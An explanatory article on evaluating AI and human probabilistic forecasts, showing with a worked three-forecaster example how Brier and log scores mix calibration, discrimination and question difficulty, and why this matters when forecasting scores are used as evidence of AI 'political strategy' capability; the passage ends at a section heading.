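# Separating calibration, discrimination and question difficulty when scoring AI forecasts

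## Why does one accuracy score not show whether a forecaster understands events?

Probabilistic forecasting means assigning an uncertain event a probability between 0 and 1, as meteorologists do for rain. In recent years, researchers have asked large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, to forecast elections, wars and inflation figures. Public leaderboards now rank the models by how close their probabilities are to the outcomes. A model's rank usually depends on one average score, and forecasters with very different knowledge can have similar averages. A high rank therefore doesn't by itself show that a model understands politics, though some readers take it as a sign that it does.

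### Questions, resolutions and base rates

The work discussed here uses yes/no questions, each with a deadline and a rule for settling the answer. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a large collection of such questions, which the Forecasting Research Institute maintains as a standing test of AI systems. Some come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, and from websites that gather forecasts from volunteers. A typical question from these sites is "Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election?" Software writes the rest from templates, using public datasets. One such question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over the current month's value by a given date. A question "resolves" when its answer is known, which is then recorded as 1 for yes or 0 for no. The market or website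 settles its own questions, and the latest figures in the dataset settle the others.

A forecaster can also make a reasonable forecast on the Niger question without knowing much about Niger. Anyone with the past figures can count how often the monthly number of protests has risen by a tenth or more, and report that share as the forecast. This is a base rate, the share of questions in a stated group that resolve yes. The group needs to be stated because any one question belongs to many groups, each with its own rate, such as protests in Niger over all months, protests there in the months before an election, or protests across West Africa. Choosing a sensible group takes some skill, and a forecaster that reports the rate honestly gives its audience true information about the group, but no information about what sets this month apart from the others.

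### The Brier score and the log score

Two formulas account for most scoring of yes/no forecasts. Write f for the forecast probability of yes and o for the outcome, 1 or 0. The Brier score is the squared difference between them, averaged over all N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster would score 0. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens, which is why Karger and colleagues treat 0.25 as the score of an uninformed forecast.

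The log score takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that actually occurred, again averaged over the questions:

Log score = (1/N) Σ ln(p), where p = f if the event happened and p = 1 − f if it did not

A higher logarithmic score is better, and the best possible score is 0 because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. Many machine-learning papers flip the sign and call the result the log loss.

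The log score and the Brier score differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large forecasting website, compares a forecast of 99% with one of 99.9%. If the event happens, the more confident forecast gains almost nothing, with a log score of −0.001 instead of −0.01. If the event does not happen, the log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9, while the Brier score, where lower is better, barely changes, from 0.980 to 0.998. A forecast of 0% for an event that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, so Metaculus limits yes/no forecasts to the range from 0.1% to 99.9%. Both scores are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes.

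### Calibration, discrimination and difficulty

Any average of this sort mixes together several things that one might want to know separately.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. As an essay in the Metaculus Journal explains, 95% of the questions to which a forecaster assigns 95% should resolve yes, as should 7% of those to which it assigns 7%. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which questions are more likely to resolve yes. Someone who learns that three in ten questions on a list resolve yes, and assigns 30% to each without reading them, is perfectly calibrated on that list.

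Discrimination is the general ability to give different forecasts to events that happen and events that do not. A forecaster can have it without being well calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gave a probability of 0.60 to every event that later happened and 0.40 to every event that did not. Anyone who noticed the pattern could use the forecasts to predict every outcome correctly, but the probabilities are poor because the events rated 60% likely happened every time. The forecaster's Brier score would be 0.16, whereas changing each 0.60 to 1 and each 0.40 to 0 would give a perfect score of 0.

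Then there is the difficulty of the questions, which has nothing to do with the forecaster. The Metaculus Journal essay approaches it through a joke about the oracle of Delphi, whose website advertises a Brier score of 0.085. King Odysseus, deciding whether the journey is worth it, wonders if the oracle has answered only easy questions, and then whether all the questions on the site are easy. His worry has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose an event has a true probability q and an ideal forecaster knows q exactly. With probability q the event happens and the forecaster pays (1 − q)²; with probability 1 − q it does not, and the forecaster pays q². The expected score is

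q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q)

A forecaster who knows an event's true probability has an expected Brier score of 0.25 if that probability is 50%, and 0.09 if it is 10%. No further insight can improve these expected scores. According to the essay, an ideal forecaster would match the oracle's 0.085 only on questions whose true probabilities were, on average, below about 9.4% or above about 90.6%. Odysseus therefore cannot tell from the score whether the oracle is a very good forecaster who answered moderately hard questions or a mediocre one who answered questions with nearly certain outcomes.

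Nobody can look up a question's difficulty, because true probabilities are never observed. The essay tries to get around this by taking the forecaster's own probabilities at face value, calculating the score they imply and comparing it with the score obtained. A large gap suggests over- or underconfidence, but the comparison fails as a measure of quality. A forecaster that says 50% to everything has an expected score of 0.25 and gets 0.25, so it shows no gap. A score needs some outside point of comparison, and the simplest is another forecaster answering the same questions. For this reason, the original rules of ForecastBench required every AI system to answer every question.

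### From forecasting scores to political strategy

A single accuracy score mixes calibration, discrimination and question difficulty, but this may not matter much to most users of forecasts. A company that wants good probabilities can buy them from whichever source has the best record on questions like its own. The mixture matters much more when the score is used as evidence of something else, such as whether the forecaster understands events.

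The proposal to treat forecasting scores as evidence of a broader ability goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper discusses how AI developers could find out whether a new model has abilities that might contribute to harm on a very large scale. It lists nine such abilities, including cyber-offence, deception and weapons acquisition. It defines another of the nine, "political strategy", as the social modelling and planning that an actor needs to gain and exercise political influence, including in settings with many actors and a rich social context. As an example of what this could include, it gives high scores in "forecasting competitions on questions relating to global affairs or political negotiations".

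They give the example in one sentence without arguing for it, but the argument is easy to make. To predict whether two governments will sign an agreement, it helps to know what each wants, what each could accept and what their domestic opponents would do about it. A political strategist needs the same knowledge to choose a move. Questions about the future also have a practical advantage as a test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that their answers cannot have been in the model's training data, whereas leaked answers are a persistent problem with other tests.

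A model could be good at predicting the result of a negotiation but clumsy at changing it. More relevant to scoring, if a forecaster can score highly by using a table of historical frequencies or repeating a price from a prediction market, a high score is little evidence that it models the parties. Shevlane and colleagues do not discuss this case, although they warn in general terms against placing too much trust in evaluation results. This matters because they recommend that developers delay or pause a model's training when the results are worrying enough.

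The idea has since been put into use. *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* (Otto, 2026) announced a website on which two advocacy groups, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, track AI progress on the nine abilities. For political strategy, the site displays Brier scores from ForecastBench, inverted and rescaled so that 100% is the best forecaster in the data and 0% is the worst. TakeOverBench's *Political strategy* page says that ForecastBench does not directly measure political strategy but is the most suitable option available. The page lists results for models up to August 2025, and the fourteen highest entries all come from models that received a human crowd's forecast with the question, where one existed. OpenAI's o3 scored 20% in that condition and 8% without the crowd's forecast, so a good part of the 20% depended on other people's work.

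The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" among the capabilities of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that could be a source of systemic risk. The code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. It names no forecasting test, but it does give benchmark scores some legal weight. A developer may skip independent external evaluation of a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and one condition for that status is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on the relevant benchmarks. Under the code, evaluations should also have external validity, so that their results can stand in for a model's behaviour outside the test. Anyone who offered a Brier score as evidence about political ability would have to show that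 it meets this standard.

### Three forecasters and a hundred questions

A small invented example shows what a Brier score measures. There are 100 questions of two kinds, and 30 of them resolve yes. Kind A has 50 questions, such as whether parties already in negotiations will sign by the end of the quarter, and half of these resolve yes. Kind B has the other 50, such as whether a particular head of government will lose office in the same quarter, and only a tenth of these resolve yes.

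Three forecasters answer every question. The constant forecaster knows only the overall base rate and always says 0.30. The category forecaster can tell A questions from B questions and knows the base rate of each, so it says 0.50 on every A question and 0.10 on every B question. The situation forecaster knows something about the individual negotiations. It can divide the A questions into 25 promising ones, of which 80% resolve yes, and 25 unpromising ones, of which 20% do. But its forecasts on these questions are too cautious, at 0.60 for the promising ones and 0.40 for the unpromising ones. It says 0.35 on the B questions.

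| Group of questions | Number | Resolve yes | Constant | Category | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A, promising | 25 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Kind A, unpromising | 25 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Kind B | 50 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| **Brier score, all questions** | 100 | 30 | **0.210** | **0.170** | **0.176** |

The constant forecaster scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 on each of the 30 questions that resolve yes and 0.30² = 0.09 on each of the other 70, for an average of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.210.

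The category forecaster gives every A question a probability of 0.50, which scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. It gives every B question 0.10, which scores 0.81 on the tenth that resolve yes and 0.01 on the rest, an average of 0.09. There are as many A questions as B questions, so its overall score is the average of 0.25 and 0.09, which is 0.170.

The situation forecaster scores 0.16 on promising A questions that resolve yes and 0.36 on those that resolve no. Since 80% resolve yes, the average is 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.20. The unpromising A questions also average 0.20, because the same figures apply with yes and no swapped. On the B questions, the forecaster scores 0.4225 on the 10% that resolve yes and 0.1225 on the rest, for an average of 0.1525. The mean of the A and B averages is 0.17625.

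A leaderboard would therefore rank the category forecaster first. The situation forecaster would come second, about 0.006 behind, although it is the only one that can tell a promising negotiation from an unpromising one. Logarithmic scoring gives the same order, with averages of −0.509 for the category forecaster, −0.542 for the situation forecaster and −0.611 for the constant forecaster.

The choice of questions could change the forecasters' ranking. On the A questions alone, the situation forecaster scores better than the category forecaster, 0.20 against 0.25. If the category forecaster had answered only the B questions, its Brier score would have been 0.09, close to the oracle's, even though it gave all fifty the same probability, 0.10.

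For the purpose that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind, the full ranking puts the less useful forecaster first. Someone hoping to influence one of the fifty negotiations could not use the category forecaster to decide where to begin, because it gives the same answer for each. If a developer replaced a model that forecast like the category forecaster with one that forecast like the situation forecaster, the Brier score would get slightly worse, so a comparison of benchmark scores like the one in the European code would show no increase in capability.

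## Do proper scores reward hedging toward base rates?

A forecaster should expect a worse Brier score if it moves its forecast away from what it believes, whether toward the base rate or anything else. In the example, the category forecaster came first by stating two historical frequencies, and the situation forecaster, whose forecasts all lay between 0.35 and 0.60, came a close second. These results do not show that the score favours caution. Knowing the base rate does improve the score a good deal, and this explains much of the category forecaster's success.

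### Why honest reports have the best expected score

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports f. By its own reckoning, its expected Brier score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

The reported probability f affects only the last term, which is zero if f = q and positive otherwise. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster that reports anything other than its belief q worsens its expected score by (f − q)².

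The expected log score is q ln f + (1 − q) ln(1 − f). Its slope in f is (q − f) / (f(1 − f)), which is positive when f is below q and negative when f is above it, so the expected score peaks at f = q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call rules like these two strictly proper because every report other than the honest one has a worse expected score. Under a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, another report can tie with the honest one.

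Absolute error, the plain distance between forecast and outcome, looks just as reasonable but fails the test. Its expected value is

q(1 − f) + (1 − q)f = q + (1 − 2q)f

This is a straight line in f, so the best report is 0 when q is below one half and 1 when it is above. Metaculus makes the same point with a fair die and a rule that awards the probability given to the actual outcome. Someone who gives a six its true probability of about 17% averages 0.72 points per roll, while someone who says 5% averages 0.80. On the example's hundred questions, the average absolute errors are 0.42 for the constant forecaster, 0.34 for the category forecaster and 0.41 for the situation forecaster. A forecaster that answered 0 to everything would average 0.30, lower than all three.

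### Hedging costs points, but base rates earn them

*Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) uses "hedging" for any report that differs from the forecaster's belief. In everyday use, the word also means playing safe. According to a note published by CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, a less extreme forecast does less damage if it turns out wrong but brings less benefit if it turns out right.

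Suppose a forecaster estimates that a negotiation has an 80% chance of success. If it reports 0.80, its Brier score will be 0.04 if the negotiation succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, with an expected value of 0.16. Reporting 0.60 instead narrows the range of possible scores but worsens the expected score to 0.20. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 0.20 gap between the forecaster's estimate and its report. Reducing the risk on one question has little benefit for a forecaster answering a hundred, because good and bad luck largely cancel out.

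The situation forecaster says 0.60 on these questions. It may believe 0.80 and hedge, or it may believe 0.60 and be underconfident. Its score is the same either way, so we can't tell from the score whether it is hedging or underconfident.

The constant forecaster has no information beyond the overall base rate, so it believes 0.30 about every question. Under a proper rule, 0.30 is also its best report, so it isn't hedging. If a share b of the questions resolve yes, always forecasting b gives a Brier score of b(1 − b). This is better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50% by (b − 0.5)², so the advantage grows as the base rate moves away from one half. On the B questions, where a tenth resolve yes, the advantage is 0.16.

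Over all hundred questions, the constant forecaster improves on 0.25 by 0.040, the category forecaster by 0.080 and the situation forecaster by 0.074. The category forecaster's whole gain comes from the B questions, where it knows only that heads of government rarely lose office in any given quarter. Forbes (2012) observes in *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules* that the Brier and log scores implicitly measure forecasters against a uniform baseline, which is 50% for a yes/no question. Few people would give a head of government a 50% chance of losing office by the end of the quarter, so the baseline is very easy to beat on such questions.

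### Where the Brier score and the log score disagree

The public forecasting site Good Judgment Open evaluates its participants with the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). The table compares the two scores' penalties when a forecaster gives an event a low probability and it happens.

| Forecast for an event that happens | Brier score | Log loss |
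|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

If the event happens, moving the forecast from 10% to 1% raises the Brier penalty by about a fifth and doubles the log loss. *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* (Merkle and Steyvers, 2013) explains the difference with a model of how forecasts are used. In the model, a forecast has many users, each of whom takes a precaution if the stated probability exceeds a personal threshold t. For a user with threshold t, a false alarm carries a loss of t and a missed event a loss of 1 − t. Adding up these losses over all thresholds, with a weight on each, gives a proper score, and the weights determine which one. Equal weights give the Brier score, up to a constant factor, while weights of 1/(t(1 − t)) give the log score. The log score gives a user with a threshold of 1% about 25 times as much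 weight as one with a threshold of 50%. It is therefore more useful to someone who cares whether a disaster has a probability of 1% or 0.1% than to someone choosing between two roughly even options.

A forecaster that incurs the infinite penalty at zero even once can never recover its average. The usual remedy is to clip forecasts to fixed limits, as Metaculus does. In a 1971 study, the statistician Robert Winkler treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, according to the blog Decision Science News. Clipping gives all forecasts beyond a limit the same score, so the rule is no longer strictly proper at the extremes. It also makes the largest possible penalty depend on the choice of limit.

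In the example, the two rules rank the forecasters in the same order, but a single forecast could change this. Suppose the category forecaster had given a 0.1% chance, instead of 10%, that one head of government would lose office, and that leader then did. Its average log loss would rise from 0.509 to 0.555, worse than the situation forecaster's 0.542. Its Brier score would rise only from 0.170 to 0.172, so it would still rank first under that rule.

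Merkle and Steyvers found the same kind of reversal in real forecasts. Their data came from a website where over 1,000 members of the public forecast world events, choosing which questions to answer. Merkle and Steyvers ranked ten people who had all answered the same 21 yes/no questions by each rule. The rank correlation between the Brier and log rankings was only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical orders. One forecaster fell from third place to last because some very confident forecasts had turned out wrong, and the winner under the log score was fourth under the Brier score. The sample is very small, and Merkle and Steyvers acknowledge that larger groups might show more stable rankings. They also cite Bickel's *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (2007), which found high correlations overall, although particular individuals could still move many places.

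In the same study, Merkle and Steyvers also compared 624 forecasters with the average forecast on the questions each had answered. The average beat 519 of them under the Brier score and a similar proportion under the log score. It beat only 333 under another strictly proper rule, which penalised low forecasts for events that happened much more heavily than high forecasts for events that didn't. The questions were worded so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, and the average forecast had been good at predicting when nothing would change but poor at predicting changes. So the choice of strictly proper rule affects how well forecasters score when they rely on the low base rate of change.

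### How contests, ratios and square roots bring back misreporting

The proofs above assume that a forecaster maximizes its expected score. If it instead maximizes something that depends on the score, such as its chance of winning a prize, reporting its true beliefs may no longer be the best strategy.

Suppose ten forecasters answer five independent questions, and the lowest Brier score wins a single prize. All ten estimate that each event has an 80% chance, and nine of them report 0.80. If the tenth does too, everyone ties and it has a one in ten chance of the prize. If it reports 0.99 throughout, it wins whenever all five events happen, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. This more than triples its chance of winning but worsens its expected Brier score from 0.160 to 0.196. With a hundred such questions, reporting 0.99 would win only if at least 90 of the events happened, which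 has a probability of about 0.6%. A small exaggeration would still improve its chances, however. If it reported 0.81, it would win whenever at least 81 of the events happened, which is nearly half the time.

Metaculus divides its tournament prizes among participants in proportion to the square of each one's total peer score, a log score measured relative to other forecasters. Squaring still leaves some incentive to gamble, because the expected square of a total equals the square of its expected value plus its variance, and bolder forecasts increase the variance. As the number of independent questions increases, the squared expected value grows much faster than the variance, so Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough questions.

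Dividing one score by another causes a related problem. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of a reference forecast, usually the base rate. A skill score of 0 means no improvement on the reference, and 1 is perfect. Gneiting and Raftery explain that skill scores are meant to compare forecasters who faced situations of different predictability, but warn that these scores are generally improper.

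The problem is worst when one calculates a ratio for each forecast and then averages the ratios. Suppose the reference forecast is the base rate, 0.30, and a forecaster believes that a negotiation has an 80% chance of success. The reference's Brier score is 0.49 if the negotiation succeeds and 0.09 if it fails. Dividing by these scores gives a squared error more than five times as much weight after a failure as after a success. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.42 rather than 0.80, so this method rewards hedging toward the base rate.

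Murphy's (1973) *Hedging and skill scores for probability forecasts* examined this version and another that takes the ratio once, after averaging over a whole collection of forecasts. Both proved improper, but the collective version encouraged only modest hedging and was approximately strictly proper with 100 or more forecasts. Jolliffe and Stephenson add that the collective score is fully proper if the base rate comes from earlier data, because the divisor is then fixed. In the example, the divisor is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the skill scores are 0 for the constant forecaster, 0.19 for the category forecaster and 0.16 for the situation forecaster. The constant forecaster no longer gets any credit, but the ranking is unchanged because every score is divided by the same number.

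The Forecasting Research Institute ran into a similar difficulty when it looked for a more readable number for ForecastBench. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A forecaster that always reports 50% scores 50% on the index, and one with perfect foresight scores 100%. The category forecaster would score 58.8% and the situation forecaster 58.0%. The post claimed that the index was strictly proper because it improves whenever the Brier score improves. Two readers pointed out that this doesn't follow, and an addendum of 5 March 2026 withdrew the claim. With one question, the square root of the squared error is the absolute error, so a forecaster that believes the probability is 70% gets the best expected score by reporting 100%. The same is true with two independent questions at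 70%.

The distortion shrinks as the number of questions grows, because the average Brier score becomes more predictable and taking its square root changes the incentives less. Kučinskas and colleagues calculate that with ten independent questions at 70%, the best report is already very close to 70%. ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions. The index also leaves the leaderboard's order unchanged, because the institute applies the formula only after averaging. Applying it to each question before averaging would have ranked the models by absolute error.

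### Winkler's attempt to give base rates no credit

Winkler (1994) challenged the credit for base rates most directly, in *Evaluating Probabilities*. He observed that the rules in use were all symmetric, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster has its worst expected score at a probability of one half. He proposed asymmetric rules to measure skill better and make scores from different situations more comparable, and tried one on a large set of rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service.

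*PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for systems that predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly, uses the version based on the Brier score. For a forecast f, an outcome o and a base rate c, it is

W = [(c − o)² − (f − o)²] / D, where D = c² if f ≤ c and D = (1 − c)² if f > c

Higher scores are better. The numerator is the improvement over the base rate's Brier score. If a forecaster believes the probability is q, the numerator's expected value is (q − c)² − (f − q)². An honest forecaster reports f = q, so it expects a score of (q − c)²/D, which is 0 when q equals the base rate and rises to 1 as q approaches 0 or 1.

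The divisor depends on the forecast and not on the outcome, so it doesn't invite the kind of misreporting that skill scores do. As long as the forecaster's report is on the same side of the base rate as its belief, the divisor is fixed and the honest report is best. If the report crosses to the other side, f is further from q than c is, and the expected score is negative. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) credits Winkler with showing that the rule is strictly proper for any constant baseline between 0 and 1, provided that the underlying score is strictly proper.

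How well the rule works in the example depends on c. In the first column of scores, c is the overall base rate of 0.30, and in the second it is 0.50 for the A questions and 0.10 for the B questions.

| Forecaster | W with one base rate | W with a base rate for each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | −0.105 |
| Category | 0.263 | 0 |
| Situation | 0.069 | 0.061 |

With one base rate, the rule removes the constant forecaster's credit as intended, but it also greatly widens the category forecaster's narrow lead over the situation forecaster. Most of this lead comes from the B questions, where the category forecaster forecasts below 0.30 and the divisor is only 0.09. With a separate base rate for each kind of question, the situation forecaster comes first and the category forecaster scores exactly zero.

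With Winkler's rule, a scorer can thus withhold credit for any base rate they have thought of, but they have to choose which one to use. A forecaster with a more detailed table of frequencies than the scorer's will still earn points by using it. Small base rates also make the scores erratic. If c is 0.02, a forecast of 0 earns 1 point when the event doesn't happen and loses 99 when it does, so a few surprises can decide the ranking.

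One could still ask for a proper score under which all constant forecasts, including the base rate, do equally badly. Meteorologists call this property equitability. Winkler's rule doesn't have it. With c at 0.30, a forecaster that always says 50% has an expected score of −0.08, so one that always gives the base rate still scores higher.

Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that no smooth proper score that averages separate scores for each question can be equitable. Write S₁(f) for the penalty if the event happens and S₀(f) for the penalty if it doesn't. Properness requires the expected penalty to be flat at the honest report, whatever the forecaster believes, so the ratio of the slopes, S₀′(f)/S₁′(f), must equal −f/(1 − f). Equitability requires all constant forecasts to have the same expected penalty at base rate b, so the same ratio must equal −b/(1 − b) at every f. No score can satisfy both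 conditions, because the first makes the ratio vary with f and the second makes it constant. Jolliffe and Stephenson regard properness as more fundamental and equitability as largely irrelevant for probability forecasts.

Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, avoid the theorem's conclusion by using a rule that isn't smooth. For a yes/no event with base rate b, the penalty is b if the forecast is above b and the event doesn't happen, and 1 − b if the forecast is at or below b and the event does happen. Otherwise the penalty is zero. The rule is proper and gives all constant forecasts the same expected penalty, but it isn't strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of the base rate a forecast falls.

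With a base rate of 0.30, the category forecaster's average penalty is 0.110, while the constant and situation forecasters both get 0.210. All the situation forecaster's forecasts are above 0.30, so its ability to tell promising negotiations from unpromising ones doesn't lower its penalty. With a separate base rate for each kind of question, the situation forecaster's penalty falls to 0.095, against 0.170 for the other two. But it would have received the same 0.095 if it had forecast 0.99 instead of 0.60 for the promising negotiations, even though a fifth of them failed.

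## How does the Murphy decomposition split a Brier score?

In the running example, the situation forecaster knows more about the questions than the category forecaster but gets a worse Brier score. Splitting the score into parts shows why. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the standard way of doing this in 1973, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

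Reliability measures calibration error, resolution measures discrimination, and uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. A forecaster wants low reliability and high resolution. The name "reliability" is awkward because a higher value means the forecasts are less reliable. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) calls the term "miscalibration" instead.

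### From groups of equal forecasts to three terms

The Murphy decomposition groups together questions that received the same forecast. For group k, fₖ is that forecast, rₖ is the share of the group's questions that resolved yes, and wₖ is the group's share of all questions. The overall base rate is b.

A group's average score follows from the algebra that showed why honest reports have the best expected score, with the observed rate rₖ in place of the forecaster's belief:

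rₖ(1 − fₖ)² + (1 − rₖ)fₖ² = rₖ(1 − rₖ) + (fₖ − rₖ)²

Averaging over the groups gives

Brier score = Σ wₖ rₖ(1 − rₖ) + Σ wₖ (fₖ − rₖ)²

According to Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, the meteorologist Frederick Sanders was apparently the first to publish this two-part version, in 1963. The sum containing the forecasts fₖ is reliability. The other sum is the score that would remain if every forecast matched its group's outcome rate. It depends partly on the questions and partly on how well the forecaster sorted them, and Murphy's version separates the two influences. Since the group rates average out to the base rate, Σ wₖ rₖ = b, and so

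Σ wₖ rₖ(1 − rₖ) = b − Σ wₖ rₖ² = b(1 − b) − Σ wₖ (rₖ − b)²

Putting this back into the score gives the full decomposition:

Brier score = Σ wₖ (fₖ − rₖ)² − Σ wₖ (rₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

Uncertainty, b(1 − b), is the score for always giving the base rate, as the constant forecaster does. It depends on which questions are chosen, and the forecaster has no influence over it. Yates illustrates this with two diagnosticians who judge whether patients have a disease. Diagnostician A has a much better Brier score than diagnostician B, 0.13 compared with 0.23, but only 10% of A's patients have the disease, compared with 45% of B's. Uncertainty is therefore 0.09 for A and 0.2475 for B. A did 0.04 worse than someone who always gave the base rate, and B did 0.0175 better.

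Subtracting uncertainty corrects for the base rate but not for other differences in difficulty between question sets. It also sets a fairly demanding standard, because the formula calculates b from the outcomes, which nobody knows in advance. As Yates points out, a layperson would probably estimate the typical default rate on personal loans much less accurately than a banker.

Reliability, Σ wₖ (fₖ − rₖ)², is the average squared gap between the forecast for each group of questions, fₖ, and the fraction of that group that resolved yes, rₖ, weighted by the group's share of all questions, wₖ. A forecaster can reduce it to zero by replacing each fₖ with rₖ, without learning anything new about any individual question.

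Resolution, Σ wₖ (rₖ − b)², measures how far the groups' outcome rates spread around the base rate. The forecasts fₖ affect it only by determining which questions are grouped together, so changing their values without changing the groups leaves resolution the same. To increase it, the forecaster has to separate questions that it previously treated alike but that turn out differently. Resolution is highest, and equals uncertainty, when each group contains only events that happened or only events that didn't.

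### The three forecasters taken apart

The outcome rates in the example are 80% for the promising negotiations, 20% for the unpromising ones and 10% for the B questions. For the situation forecaster, which said 0.60, 0.40 and 0.35, the two terms are

Reliability = 0.25 × (0.60 − 0.80)² + 0.25 × (0.40 − 0.20)² + 0.5 × (0.35 − 0.10)² = 0.051

Resolution = 0.25 × (0.80 − 0.30)² + 0.25 × (0.20 − 0.30)² + 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.30)² = 0.085

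| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Category | 0 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Situation | 0.051 | 0.085 | 0.210 | 0.176 | 0.125 |

The situation forecaster has more than twice the category forecaster's resolution, but it loses this advantage through poor calibration. The B questions, where it forecast 35% for events that happened 10% of the time, account for 0.031 of its 0.051 in calibration error.

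The last column shows the effect of recalibration, which replaces each stated probability with the outcome rate among the questions given that probability. Here, 0.60 becomes 0.80, 0.40 becomes 0.20 and 0.35 becomes 0.10. The situation forecaster's score falls from 0.176 to 0.125, which moves it from second place to first without any new information about the negotiations or heads of government. The category forecaster's score doesn't change because its probabilities already matched the outcome rates.

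Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that the recalibrated forecast has the best average score obtainable from the original forecasts alone. He also compared forecasters using DeGroot and Fienberg's idea that one forecaster is "sufficient" for another if its forecasts contain at least as much information about the outcomes. The situation forecaster is sufficient for the category forecaster because replacing its 0.60 and 0.40 with 0.50, and its 0.35 with 0.10, reproduces the category forecaster's answers exactly. Bröcker showed that a sufficient forecaster always has at least as much resolution as the other, but can still have a worse total score if it is badly calibrated.

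Switching from the category forecaster to the situation forecaster improves resolution but not the Brier score. A user could easily recover that advantage with a record of past forecasts and a table of corrections. But the figure of 0.125 comes from outcomes already known, and the same corrections work on new questions only if the forecaster keeps making the same errors.

In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. Half the cells were, so uncertainty was 0.25. Among the novices who would later see an AI's cautious probabilities, reliability initially averaged 0.063 and resolution 0.058. This implies a Brier score of about 0.255, slightly worse than answering 50% to every image, even though these novices classified about 70% of the cells correctly. After they practised with the AI, their reliability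 without it improved to 0.041. Their resolution rose by only 0.010, which was not distinguishable from the changes in the other groups. The novices had mainly learned to give less extreme probabilities, and a single accuracy score could not have separated this from learning to recognise the cells.

### The same subtraction for the log score

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a shorter way to get Murphy's result from three Brier scores, those of the original forecasts, the recalibrated forecasts and the base rate. Reliability is the original score minus the recalibrated score, resolution is the base rate's score minus the recalibrated score, and uncertainty is the base rate's score. For the situation forecaster, reliability is 0.176 − 0.125 = 0.051, resolution is 0.210 − 0.125 = 0.085, and uncertainty is 0.210.

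The same subtraction works with any other score. For the log loss, the base rate's score is −b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b), which information theorists call entropy. The squared gap between an observed rate r and a stated probability p gives way to the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(r, p) = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

D is zero when p equals r and grows as they move apart. The decomposition becomes

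Log loss = Σ wₖ D(rₖ, fₖ) − Σ wₖ D(rₖ, b) + entropy of b

In the example, the entropy is 0.611. The situation forecaster has a reliability of 0.130 and a resolution of 0.198. Its log loss is the entropy plus reliability minus resolution, which is 0.542 up to rounding. The category forecaster has a reliability of 0 and a resolution of 0.102, for a log loss of 0.509. Recalibration would lower the situation forecaster's log loss to 0.413, so poor calibration explains its second place under both the log and Brier scores.

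The split is also useful with the log score, which gives an infinite penalty if a forecaster assigns 0% to several questions and one of them resolves yes. That penalty makes the reliability term infinite, but the resolution term stays finite.

Bröcker proved that reliability and resolution can't be negative under any strictly proper score. Siegert adds that one can choose a more demanding reference forecast than the base rate, and recommends doing so when the outcomes follow an obvious pattern. He tested forecasts of average European temperatures for 27 summers, using a counterpart of the Brier score for continuous quantities. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees when measured against the historical spread of temperatures, but only 0.043 when measured against a simple prediction from the previous summer's temperature. That simple prediction therefore accounted for almost half of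 the forecasts' apparent skill.

### Resolution ignores direction

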